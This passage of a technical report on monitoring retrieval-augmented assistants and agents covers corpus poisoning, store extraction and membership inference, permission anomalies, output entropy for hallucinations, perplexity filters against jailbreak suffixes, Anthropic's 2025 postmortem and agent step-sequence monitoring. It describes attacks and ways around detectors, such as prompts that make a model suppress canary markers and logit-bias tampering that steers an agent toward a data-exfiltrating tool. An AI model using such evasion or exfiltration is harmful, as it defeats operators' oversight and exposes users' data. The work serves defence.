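Attackers can exploit this by planting misleading documents where the search will find them, which is called corpus poisoning. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a web page that repeats the terms of a scientific question and adds misleading text. The page can push real evidence out of the results without any change to the query or the search software. According to *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), the embeddings of poisoned documents are often so close to the query's that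 a classifier using embeddings alone may confuse these documents with relevant ones.

Operators can detect some retrieval errors by running test questions with known answers. Suppose they run 200 every hour, and the search normally returns the right passage for 190. A drop to 150 reveals a damaged index even if every search runs without an error and returns high-scoring results. The test questions won't reveal a poisoned document aimed at a question outside the set.

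### Failure rates and small counts

Suppose 1% of the assistant's retrievals normally fail outright. The assistant makes about 1,040 retrievals in five minutes, or 1,000 in round numbers. If failures are independent, their number follows a binomial distribution. For n retrievals with failure rate p, the mean and standard deviation are

mean = np, standard deviation = √(np(1 − p))

The operator therefore expects 10 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. A window with 25 failures has a z-score of 4.8 and is a clear spike. Chance alone produces 25 or more failures in about one window in 24,000 by the exact binomial formula, or once every twelve weeks.

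When the failure probability p is small, the number of failures per window has a longer upper tail than a normal distribution. A three-sigma limit flags windows with 20 or more failures. These make up 0.33% of healthy windows, rather than the 0.135% a normal distribution would predict, and cause about one false alarm a day.

Customers who make few retrievals cause a bigger problem, because chance failures can trigger false alarms. The assistant makes about 10,000 retrievals in 48 minutes. If 500 customers used it equally, each would make 20 retrievals and average 0.2 failures. Two failures give a z-score of 4, even though a customer would have two or more by chance in 1.7% of windows. Across 500 customers, that causes about eight false alarms per window, or 250 a day.

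The operator can require a minimum number of failures before raising an alarm, but this makes real faults harder to catch. The last column below assumes a fault that makes 10% of one customer's retrievals fail.

| Failures needed in 20 retrievals | False alarms a day, 500 customers | Chance of catching the fault in one window |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 253 | 61% |
| 3 | 15 | 32% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 13% |

Another option is to wait until a customer has made enough retrievals for a stable estimate. A common rule of thumb is to require at least five expected failures, which means 500 retrievals at a 1% failure rate. A customer who makes 20 retrievals every 48 minutes takes 20 hours to reach 500.

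Pooling is faster if the operator groups customers who share something that can break, such as a storage server. Fifty customers on one server make 1,000 retrievals in 48 minutes, with 10 expected failures. If the server starts to fail 3% of retrievals, the group's count rises to about 30, although more than half of the customers still see no failures. But pooling hides a fault that affects a single customer. If 10% of one customer's retrievals fail, the group's expected total rises only from 10 to about 12. Running both a pooled chart and a customer chart with a strict minimum count is therefore worthwhile.

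Different kinds of failure also need separate charts. Suppose refusals make up a tenth of all failures, and the operator expects one refusal in a window of 1,000 retrievals. Eight refusals would happen by chance in about one window in 100,000. On a chart of all failures, they would raise the total from 10 to 17, which is within the three-sigma limit.

All these figures assume that failures are independent. If a program retries a failed search three times, one broken request can count as four failures, so the detector should count each request once.

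### Scores after an index rebuild

Match scores depend on the embedding model that produced them. If the operator rebuilds the index with a new embedding model and the median score of the best passage drops from 0.82 to 0.74, every customer's detector may report low scores at once. If the assistant also discards passages that score below 0.75, more than half of its searches return nothing because the cutoff is outdated, although it looks as if documents have been lost.

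Zhang and colleagues list drift after an index refresh as one cause of model drift. An engineer can run the same few hundred queries on the old and new indexes to tell a harmless change in the scale of the scores from real damage to retrieval. If both indexes return nearly the same passages in nearly the same order, only the scale has changed, and the operator can reset the baseline and the minimum score. If they return different passages, somebody has to read a sample to see which index is better.

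### Document dominance and provenance

A poisoned document can sometimes be detected because it appears in search results too often. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking whether one document dominates the results of otherwise unrelated sessions, and call such a document a sinkhole. Suppose the most popular document normally appears in 3% of a customer's sessions, but one uploaded yesterday now appears in 40%, in response to questions about leases, payroll and parking. The new document may be poisoned, or it may be legitimately relevant to all these topics, as a staff handbook would be. The detector needs only document identifiers and session tags to find it, but someone has to open it to check whether it is poisoned.

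*Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) provides some evidence on how often this signal would work. Thornton created pairs of documents meant to be retrieved together for one harmful query but not for harmless ones. In a sample of encyclopaedia articles, the documents from 25 such attacks were retrieved for 92 to 100% of harmless test queries on average, so a dominance check would probably have exposed them. Among 67,941 questions and answers about computer security, many of the 50 attacks stayed hidden, meaning fewer than 30% of harmless queries retrieved them. The paper reports the share of hidden attacks as 62% in one table and 48% in another. These rates are rough because each scenario used only five harmless queries, but they suggest that a poisoned document is harder to notice in a specialised collection that already uses the attacker's vocabulary.

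Thornton also describes a detector for documents that suddenly become popular after nobody has retrieved them for a long time. He did not test it, because that would require records from a system in long-term use. Sudden popularity can also be harmless, for example when a court case leads people to look up a forgotten lease.

The operator can also look for suspicious changes before anyone retrieves a document. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording each document's source, its author or the connector that imported it, and how recently it changed. A hash of each passage reveals unexpected edits. They warn that attackers may time their edits to periods of heavy traffic. At each index update, they suggest looking for spikes in additions or removals, groups of near-duplicates from one source, and shifts in the embeddings. A customer uploading 20 years of standard contracts would set off most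 of these checks, so the alerts work best as a reason to delay indexing until someone has confirmed the upload.

### Queries that map the store

Some attackers query a document store to find out what it contains. Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for successive queries that are almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. They propose this for services that return embeddings directly, where an attacker can reconstruct hidden text by making small changes to a sentence. In a document store, the same signal could reveal someone repeatedly rewording a question to get at one confidential clause. Zhang and colleagues also describe "retrieval shotgunning", in which a user asks unusually broad questions to retrieve as many documents as possible.

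Coverage, the number of different passages a user has retrieved, is a better signal of an attempt to copy the whole store than near-identical queries are. Such queries keep returning the same passages, so they are of little use for copying. Suppose a customer's store contains 5,000 passages and each search returns five. Copying everything takes at least 1,000 searches. If each search returned five passages at random, reaching 90% of the store would take about 2,300. An ordinary session has three searches, which return at most 15 different passages.

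An attacker who divides 2,300 searches among 50 accounts needs only 46 from each, so the operator also has to measure coverage for groups of linked accounts. High coverage can be a false alarm, since auditors reviewing every contract also retrieve much of the store, sometimes in a single week.

### Experiments on poisoned documents

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested whether match scores and similar data can reveal poisoning. They used PoisonedRAG, an existing attack that plants passages written to match particular questions and assert false answers. They took 100 questions each from two public collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and the search returned five passages per question. They set each detector's threshold so that about 1% of 500 clean queries would raise an alarm.

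Two of the six detectors worked in some conditions. One measured the gap between the retrieved passages' match scores, and the other measured how widely the scores were spread. The results below count only questions where the model's answer contained the attacker's false answer.

| Collection | Planted passages per question | Caught by score gap | Caught by score spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 59 of 60 | 59 of 60 |
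| HotpotQA | 5 | 0 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 32 of 64 | 36 of 64 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 1 of 92 | 1 of 92 |

Detection probably collapsed because a single planted passage stands out from four ordinary ones, whereas with five planted passages per HotpotQA question, all five results were poisoned and there were no ordinary passages to compare them with. Even with looser thresholds, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 20% per query, no detector caught more than four of the 96 HotpotQA cases. The collapse also occurred with a different answering model and with two other ways of encoding the passages.

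A third detector used the lowest of the five scores. With five planted passages on HotpotQA, it ranked every poisoned result as more normal than every clean one, so an alarm for unusually high minimum scores would have separated them perfectly. Dahal and Xiong did not reverse the rule after seeing the attack, because that would have fitted the detector to it. An operator could set limits in both directions in advance, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work against an attacker who makes the passages slightly less similar to the question.

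The score detectors need only the scores from the optional document list, not any text. They raised false alarms for 0.5% to 1% of clean HotpotQA queries. For the document assistant, a 1% rate would mean about 3,000 false alarms a day, so the operator would need a much stricter threshold or a second check.

Thornton compared how often each document appears for sensitive queries and for harmless ones.

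score = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

A score near 1 means that nearly all the queries that retrieve the document are sensitive. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, this detector found 16.7% of poisoned documents in the security collection and 66.7% in the encyclopaedia. The method uses retrieval counts, but someone must first read or classify the text of queries to label the sensitive ones. A genuine document about security weaknesses may also get a high score.

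The paper predicts fewer than 10 false alarms a day at this setting, and describes 0.01% as one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals. However, its figures of 6.8 and 9.7 alarms a day are exactly 0.01% of the number of documents in each collection. These figures are correct if the detector scores every document once a day. If it instead made a decision at every retrieval, the document assistant would get about 30 false alarms a day. Thornton calls the detection results exploratory.

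Other methods need the text and access to a model. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) presents TRACE, which measures how strongly individual tokens in the retrieved documents influence the answer and looks for influential tokens that recur across several documents. TRACE is less sensitive when attackers plant only a few documents, which is where the score gap worked best, so the two methods might complement each other, though neither paper tests the combination. TRACE also can't distinguish agreement among planted documents from agreement among correct ones.

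An operator who rents a model could run a separate open model to check documents before indexing them. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* examines the text of documents using gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes in its input. Checking each document once on arrival takes less computation than checking it at every retrieval.

### Experiments on extraction and probing

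An attacker may only want to know whether the store contains a particular document, such as a law firm's contract with a certain company. Researchers call this membership inference. *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) presents Mirabel, a detector for queries that are suspiciously similar to a single document. It uses the similarity scores the search has already computed to rank passages, and also identifies the likely target.

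The best score rises with the size of the store, because a larger store has more chances of a close match. Mirabel therefore uses the Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random values. If a is the distribution's location and b its scale, the threshold that a fraction ρ of values exceed is

threshold = a + bc, where c = −ln(−ln(1 − ρ))

Suppose a query's similarities to 5,000 passages are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest similarity would typically be about 0.66, and the threshold for ρ = 5% is about 0.73. A query whose highest similarity is 0.95 is probably aimed at one passage. In the paper's tests, most queries aimed at documents in the store exceeded the threshold, while harmless queries and those aimed at absent documents stayed below it.

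A lawyer who pastes a sentence from a contract into a question would also get a very high score, even after rewording the question. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026), which presents an attack of this kind, suggests extending Mirabel to look at related queries across a session, partly to reduce false positives. If the same document keeps coming up within a short time, the system could ask for stronger authentication or temporarily refuse to answer. The paper says this would not be a complete solution.

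*Let Them Steal* (2026) provides some evidence on scoring whole sessions, although it concerns copying a model rather than a document store. Its suspicion score uses query length, certain keywords and the number of queries so far, so it needs the text of the queries. None of 500 simulated harmless sessions, each with 50 queries, reached the alarm threshold of 0.60, while the attacker averaged 0.86. But the most demanding harmless users came close, with a 95th percentile of 0.57. Zero alarms in 500 sessions is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.6%, or 600 of the document assistant's sessions a day.

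Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, argue that no single interaction reliably shows whether a user is trying to extract the contents of the retrieval store, because normal answers also draw on them. Their system, CanaryRAG, inserts meaningless marker strings into the retrieved passages. A normal answer should never contain a marker, so if one appears, the system stops the answer and raises an alarm.

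An attacker who knows about the markers can tell the model to leave them out or disguise the text. CanaryRAG therefore runs the model a second time on the same query, with an added instruction to print the markers. If the second output lacks them, the user's query has probably suppressed them.

| Attack | Detected with markers alone | Detected with the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
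| Attacker suppresses the markers | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker disguises the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

The researchers also ran two automated attacks, with up to 1,500 attempts each, against stores of 500 passages. Without a defence, the attacks recovered between 50% and 97% of the passages. With CanaryRAG, they recovered between 0.2% and 8.8%, even though they could continue after an alarm.

Between 0.08% and 0.15% of harmless queries raised a false alarm. If all 300 of the document assistant's hostile requests were ordinary extraction attempts, CanaryRAG would catch about 298 of them and raise 240 to 450 false alarms a day. There could be more false alarms, because the assistant's users often ask for the exact wording of a clause, and the model might copy a marker along with it. Xie and colleagues assume that legitimate word-for-word quotation mostly concerns public documents. They also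 exclude attackers who extract individual facts through narrow questions.

CanaryRAG needs control over the model's input and the text of its output, so ordinary telemetry is not enough to run it. The second run raises total computation to about 1.9 times normal but adds little delay because the two runs are simultaneous.

### A permissions change or an intruder

Suppose the store normally refuses one retrieval every five minutes, then refuses 40 in the next five. An administrator may have restricted a folder that many people use, or an intruder may be trying folders to see which ones open. The error type and count are the same in both cases, so the operator has to look at other fields to tell them apart.

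| Further evidence | Permissions change | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts refused | 32 | 1 |
| Folders refused | The one that changed | 38, mostly unrelated |
| Earlier access | The same people opened the folder last week | The account has never opened these folders |
| Configuration log | An administrator changed the folder's permissions at 10:44 | No related change |
| Queries | Everyday questions | Broad questions, or one question reworded many times |

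Earlier access is probably the most useful of these fields. An employee who has just moved to another department may be refused access to dozens of folders, and the number of accounts and folders involved would look the same for an intruder. But the records will show that the employee used those folders until recently. A configuration change is weaker evidence of a harmless cause, because an intruder with administrator rights could have made it, or an intruder could happen to be active on the same morning.

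The standard retrieval span doesn't record the user or the permission rule that caused the refusal. Zhang and colleagues recommend a separate log that links each user and query to the documents retrieved, so the operator can check those documents against the user's access rights. If this log also includes the trace identifier, an engineer can connect a refusal to the rest of the session.

Before ranking documents, many search systems filter out those the user is not allowed to see. They then return a shorter list or an empty result instead of a refusal, so the operator also needs a count of the documents the filter removed.

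A change that gives people too much access is harder to notice, because refusals go down. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a junior developer asks about a project's financial risks and receives content from a restricted salary file, because the search never checked permissions. The retrieval succeeds and may score well. To catch the error, the operator has to compare the returned documents with an independent copy of the access rules, since the live rules may contain the mistake.

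## Output entropy: what a change in the model's uncertainty can reveal

A model can write a bad answer even when the search returns the right passages. The call's duration and token counts may look normal, so the operator also needs a signal from the output itself. One candidate is the model's uncertainty about each token it produces, which software can measure without anyone reading the answer.

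### Uncertainty about the next token

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the serving software picks one token. Next-token entropy, H, measures how widely the probability is spread across the vocabulary.

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Suppose the assistant has written "The tenant must give two months'" and only four tokens can follow. If "notice" has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, H is about 0.24 bits. If all four have a probability of 0.25, H is 2 bits, the highest possible value for four tokens. Output entropy is the average of H over all the tokens in an answer.

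Surprisal is −log₂ p for the token that appears. In the confident case, "notice" has a surprisal of 0.04 bits and each of the others 6.6 bits. Entropy is the average of these surprisals, weighted by probability, so over a long answer from the model, average surprisal and average entropy should be almost equal. They can differ widely when the model scores text it didn't write. If a user's prompt has "zebra" where the model gave "notice" most of the probability, the surprisal may be 20 bits although the entropy at that point is still 0.24 bits.

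Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. An average of 2 bits gives a perplexity of 4, about the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

### Spread of meanings, wordings and letters

Output entropy can be high simply because an answer can be phrased in many good ways. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by measuring the spread of meanings over several answers to the same question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put two answers in the same group if each logically implies the other. They then add the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculate the entropy across the groups.

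Suppose the assistant gives ten differently worded answers to the tenant question. If all ten say two months, they form one group and the semantic entropy is zero. If five say two months, three say one month and two say three months, the semantic entropy is about 1.5 bits. The entropy of the exact wordings is 3.3 bits in both cases, so it doesn't show that the model is guessing in the second. These figures use a simpler version of the method, which counts the answers in each group and doesn't need the model's probabilities.

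Character entropy can be calculated without a model, using only how often each letter appears in the finished text. A sentence repeated 50 times has almost the same letter frequencies as a single copy, so character entropy misses the repetition. A compression program would detect it, because the repeated text shrinks to a fraction of its length. But a wrong answer in normal English compresses about as well as a right one.

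### What raises and lowers output entropy

Output entropy falls when the model gets into a repetition loop. Once it has written the same sentence several times, another copy becomes very likely, and the entropy approaches zero.

Entropy also falls when a model recites text. Zhang and colleagues note that models are typically more confident about text from their training data. In their example, an attacker asks a medical assistant about a rare patient record and requests the token probabilities. A confidence near 100% suggests that the record was in the training data. They recommend flagging unusually low entropy on rare or complex inputs, as well as repeated requests at temperature zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. The document assistant would often trigger the low-entropy flag, because it becomes just as confident when it copies a clause from a lease it has been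 given.

Entropy rises when the input is unfamiliar, such as a badly scanned contract full of broken words. It also tends to rise after a decoding fault puts a wrong token in the answer, because the model has to continue text unlike its training data.

Several harmless changes have effects of the same size. One is a change in temperature, the number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before turning them into probabilities. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increases the entropy of the confident example from 0.24 bits to 0.74, and lowering it to 0.5 reduces the entropy to about 0.005. The change appears in the records only if the software calculates entropy after applying the temperature. A model is also usually less certain in a language with little training data, and a model update can shift every average at once.

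Changes in what people ask for are harder to spot. Suppose quotations from leases average 0.3 bits and summaries average 0.9. If summaries go from 20% to 50% of the assistant's answers at the end of the month, the overall average rises from 0.42 to 0.60, even though the model handles each task as before. A separate baseline for each task prevents this false alarm, but the operator needs a way to label the tasks.

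### Measuring it in a live stream

The server already calculates the probabilities, so measuring entropy takes only one more sum over the vocabulary for each token. The software adds each H to a running total and, when the answer ends, writes the average, the maximum and the number of tokens to the span. Keeping all the probabilities would be impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a 180-token answer would take 36 megabytes, and the assistant's daily traffic would take about 11 terabytes.

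The maximum token entropy is worth keeping because an average hides short spikes. A single token with 10 bits of entropy raises the average of a 180-token answer from 0.50 bits to only 0.55. A CUSUM can also track entropy as each token is generated, so that the system can stop an answer before it is complete.

Operators who rent a model typically see only a few of the most likely tokens at each step (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025, *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*). Suppose the top five have probabilities of 0.80, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The remaining 0.09 could belong to nine tokens or to the rest of the vocabulary, so the true entropy could be anywhere between 1.4 and 2.6 bits. Rescaling the five to add up to 1 gives 0.75 bits, which is far too low. The error is small when the model is confident and grows as the probability spreads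 out, so it is largest on the uncertain answers, which matter most for detection.

A detector can still work when only some of the token probabilities are available. Moslonka and Garnier trained one on the entropy contributions of the top-ranked tokens and report that ten tokens per step were enough for it to perform well on question answering.

If the interface returns no probabilities, the operator can sample several answers and compare their meanings, or have a second, open model score the text. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such scoring measures the second model's uncertainty, which may differ from the first's because the second model has other knowledge or a different style. Providers also have a security reason to withhold probabilities. Zhang and colleagues recommend an alarm whenever ordinary clients receive them, because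 of attacks like the one on the patient record.

### Substitutes for entropy

Some cheaper signals need no probabilities at all.

| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Harmless cause of the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Output length | Answers that are cut short or padded | More requests for summaries |
| Repeated phrases | A repetition loop | A table with many similar rows |
| Refusal rate | An update that made the model too cautious | One customer working on a sensitive case |
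| Finish reason `length` | A loop that runs to the token limit | Longer documents |
| Share of answers in the required format | A broken instruction | A new type of request |
| Questions quickly rephrased | Unhelpful answers | A user who has changed their mind |

Only length and finish reason are among the standard fields. The software has to calculate the others from the text, but it can store the results as numbers. The tianpan.co blog post *Why Your LLM Alerting Is Always Two Weeks Late* suggests sorting answers into 25-token length bins and comparing each day's distribution with that of the past week. It also suggests tracking refusals separately for each kind of question, since a jump in one kind may not be visible in the total. The post gives alarm thresholds but not the data behind them.

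Finish reasons are effective because they are easy to count. If 0.5% of the assistant's answers normally reach the token limit, that is about 62 an hour, with a standard deviation of about 8 if they are independent. A loop that doubles the rate raises the count to 125, eight standard deviations above normal.

A confident answer after a failed search is suspicious in a different way. Zhang and colleagues recommend comparing how certain an answer sounds with how strong the retrieved evidence is. The document assistant could flag low output entropy when the search also returns nothing, though neither alone is unusual enough to justify an alarm.

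### Semantic entropy and hallucinated answers

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no basis in the sources. Farquhar and colleagues look for one type, which they call confabulations: wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers the same question again. They tested 30 combinations of models and question sets, sampling ten answers per question.

Their main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

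This was a clear improvement, but 0.790 is modest for an alarm. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, such an alarm would catch about 44% of wrong answers at a false-alarm rate of 10%, or 12% at 1%.

The experiment also differs from the document assistant's work in that the researchers left out the source passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. The assistant always supplies passages, and some of its worst errors come from them. If a search returns a lease that a newer one has replaced, the model may give the old notice period ten times out of ten, with a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't catch errors the model makes consistently. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations*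 makes the related point that an explanation can be invalid even when the model is statistically confident in every step.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. Sampling ten answers for every request would add three million answers a day for the document assistant, plus the comparisons between them. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimates semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate it with less computation.

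*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) returns to token entropy, combining its average and maximum into a score. Calculating the score requires one answer and access to its token probabilities. The paper reports better detection than any other method of this kind on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models. It also proves that the detection rate approaches 100% as answers get longer, but this result applies only if real hallucinations meet the proof's statistical assumptions.

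### Perplexity filters and adversarial prompts

A detector can also measure entropy and surprisal on prompts, before the model writes anything. In 2023 researchers showed that an optimisation program could find strings of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, stopped a model from refusing. The strings were mostly gibberish, so a perplexity filter seemed an obvious defence.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested a filter that flags prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. The threshold was the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through. It caught every attack prompt the optimiser had produced, but it also flagged about one in ten ordinary instructions. When the attackers also optimised for low perplexity, 17% to 32% of their prompts, depending on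 the length of the added string, passed a filter that examined ten tokens at a time.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that a perplexity filter can raise false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics, which naturally have high perplexity, so a single threshold may not suit every topic. According to the paper, the filter would add little or no computation but would probably work only against text that people can't read.

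An attacker who writes ordinary sentences avoids the perplexity filter. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested jailbreaks that disguise the meaning of a request rather than adding gibberish. Across 3,000 records and five thresholds, the filter never fired, although 346 of the records were successful jailbreaks. The paper calls this a deployment failure, since the filter's inventors had warned that it wouldn't catch prompts written by people.

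*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a detector intended to catch optimised strings that read smoothly. The detector measures next-token entropy as the model reads the prompt. Its baseline is the median and median absolute deviation of entropy over the application's standing instructions, and it runs a CUSUM with k = 0 over the user's prompt tokens.

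The evaluation used 1,012 attacks from five families and 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity, so that a plain perplexity filter did no better than chance. The table compares the paper's detector with the best filter that calculates perplexity over short windows.

| Model | Windowed perplexity, F1 | Entropy CUSUM, F1 | Windowed perplexity, AUROC | Entropy CUSUM, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
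| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

On LLaMA-2-7B, 20.5% of the prompts that raised an alarm were harmless. Together with the F1 score, this implies a detection rate of about 84% and a false-alarm rate of about 22%. At that false-alarm rate, the document assistant would flag about 65,000 harmless requests a day. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless prompts in the test were deliberately difficult.

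The improvement came mainly from the CUSUM. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues applied the same CUSUM to surprisal on LLaMA-2-7B, F1 rose to 0.87, higher than with entropy. They kept entropy because the standing instructions give it a natural baseline.

When each attack family was left out of setting the threshold and then used for testing, average F1 fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below that of windowed perplexity. Much of this drop occurs because each family has only 100 to 312 attacks against the same 1,012 harmless prompts, so false alarms lower F1 more. With 200 attacks, F1 would fall to about 0.57 even if the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same.

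The detector may be more useful as a first stage before LLaMA Guard, a separate model that classifies unsafe text and took about half a second per prompt. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks, running the entropy detector first could avoid 42% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard without lowering the combined F1 score. The entropy detector does not cover instructions hidden in retrieved documents, and an attacker who knows about it could try to keep entropy steady.

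### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the best public account of degraded output in a large service. It describes three faults, none involving an attacker, that made some of Claude's answers worse between early August and mid-September 2025.

| Fault | Start | Effect on answers | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Lower quality, with few outward signs | From 4 September |
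| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug in token selection | 25–26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | From 4 September |

The routing fault at first sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Routing was "sticky", so once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, while other users saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

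The compiler bug had a longer history. Different steps in choosing a token used different numerical precision and sometimes ranked different tokens as most likely. Anthropic had worked around a related problem in December 2024. Removing the workaround in August exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

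Anthropic checked releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trials on small groups. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to the load-balancing change. User reports, rather than an automatic alarm, led to the investigation. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident log, shows that the company was still identifying affected models on 12 September.

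Anthropic then developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service and develop better tools for investigating complaints. The postmortem does not mention output entropy.

Entropy might have helped detect the compiler bug. Suppose the bug drops the token "notice", which has a probability of 0.97, and leaves three tokens with 0.01 each. Entropy calculated before the fault is still 0.24 bits, but the token that appears has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Average surprisal would therefore rise above average entropy. If every position had these probabilities and the fault struck one token in a hundred, the gap would reach three standard errors after about 2,800 tokens, or 16 answers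 of ordinary length. But if the software calculated entropy after the fault, the three remaining tokens would be equally likely and there would be no gap.

The misconfigured servers would have been harder to catch this way, because the fault gave the wrong tokens a high probability. If a Thai word gets a probability of 0.97 in place of "notice", entropy and surprisal both look normal at that point. A simple check for unexpected characters would catch the error immediately.

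How early an entropy monitor could have detected the routing fault depends on how it grouped requests. Suppose the fault doubled the entropy of affected answers from 0.5 to 1 bit, though the postmortem gives no reason to assume this, and that the hourly average normally has a standard deviation of 0.02 bits. With 0.8% of requests affected, the average rises by 0.004 bits, too little to notice. At 16%, it rises by 0.08 bits, or four standard deviations. Separate averages for each group of servers could have shown the difference from the start.

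### Does a shift in entropy mean a compromise?

A shift in output entropy may mean that an attacker has taken control, but not every shift does. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which an intruder with full access to a server changes the logit bias, a number added to a token's raw score, so that an agent keeps choosing a tool that sends data out. Adding 3 to the score of one of four equally likely tokens lowers the entropy from 2 bits to 0.76.

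1. In healthy operation, output entropy stays close to a known baseline.
2. A compromise moves it away from that baseline.
3. Nothing else moves it as far.

Output entropy in a healthy system is stable only while the model, temperature, language and mix of tasks stay the same. An operator can meet that condition fairly well by keeping separate baselines.

Causes other than a compromise can move entropy just as far, contrary to the claim that nothing else does. A new temperature setting can triple it, and so can a change in what customers ask for. Faults like Anthropic's can move it too. Suppose one hour in 10,000 involves a compromise, half of all compromises shift entropy past the threshold, and harmless causes do so in 1% of the other hours. Only about one alarm in 200 would then come from a compromise.

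Steady entropy does not show that a system is safe either. That conclusion, unlike inferring a compromise from a shift, assumes that a compromise always changes entropy, which is false. The 346 jailbreaks in *Breaking the Assumptions* were fluent enough to pass at every threshold. A thief with a stolen key can ask ordinary questions, and a model that repeats a planted document may do so with complete confidence. Even the altered logit bias changes entropy only at the few points where the agent chooses a tool, so the average over a long answer would hardly change.

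An unexplained shift in entropy is still worth investigating. The operator can first check for a new model version, a changed temperature or a different mix of tasks, and then compare the running configuration with the approved one. That comparison would reveal the altered logit bias whether or not the entropy had changed.

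## Sequences of steps: detecting trouble across a whole session

An agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model chooses a tool, software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose the next step, until it decides that the task is finished. The telemetry of a run is therefore a sequence of steps, and some problems appear only in their order. For example, when an agent picks the wrong tool, the average entropy of its output may hardly change, but the order of its steps does.

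Suppose the operator of the document assistant adds an agent that can search, open documents, calculate and send email. A customer asks the agent to add up the rents in three leases and email the total to an accountant.

| Run | Steps |
|---|---|
| Healthy | search, open, open, open, calculate, email |
| Wrong order | search, open, open, open, email, calculate |
| Loop | search, search, search, and so on |

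The first two runs contain the same six steps, so their step counts, durations and token totals may be identical. But in the second run, the accountant receives a total that the agent has not yet calculated.

The simplest way to detect steps in the wrong order is to estimate from healthy runs how often each step follows every other step, and then calculate the total surprisal of a new run.

surprisal of a run = −Σ log₂ P(step | previous step)

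If a calculation leads to an email nine times out of ten, but opening a document does so only once in 1,000 times, the email's surprisal is 0.15 bits in the healthy run and about 10 bits in the faulty one. No single step in the loop is unusual. If 30% of searches lead straight to another search, the surprisal of each repeat is only 1.7 bits, but twenty repeats in a row add up to 35 bits, or a chance of about one in 29 billion. Surprisal also accumulates over long healthy runs, so a CUSUM, which subtracts an allowance at every step, makes a better alarm than the total.

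Looking at pairs of steps isn't enough when a step depends on something much earlier. For example, the customer's policy may require a permission check before any email, and that check may come ten steps earlier. A recurrent neural network can handle this because it updates a running summary of the whole run after each step. Three recent studies monitor agents with such networks, trained on very different data.

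### A monitor trained only on healthy runs

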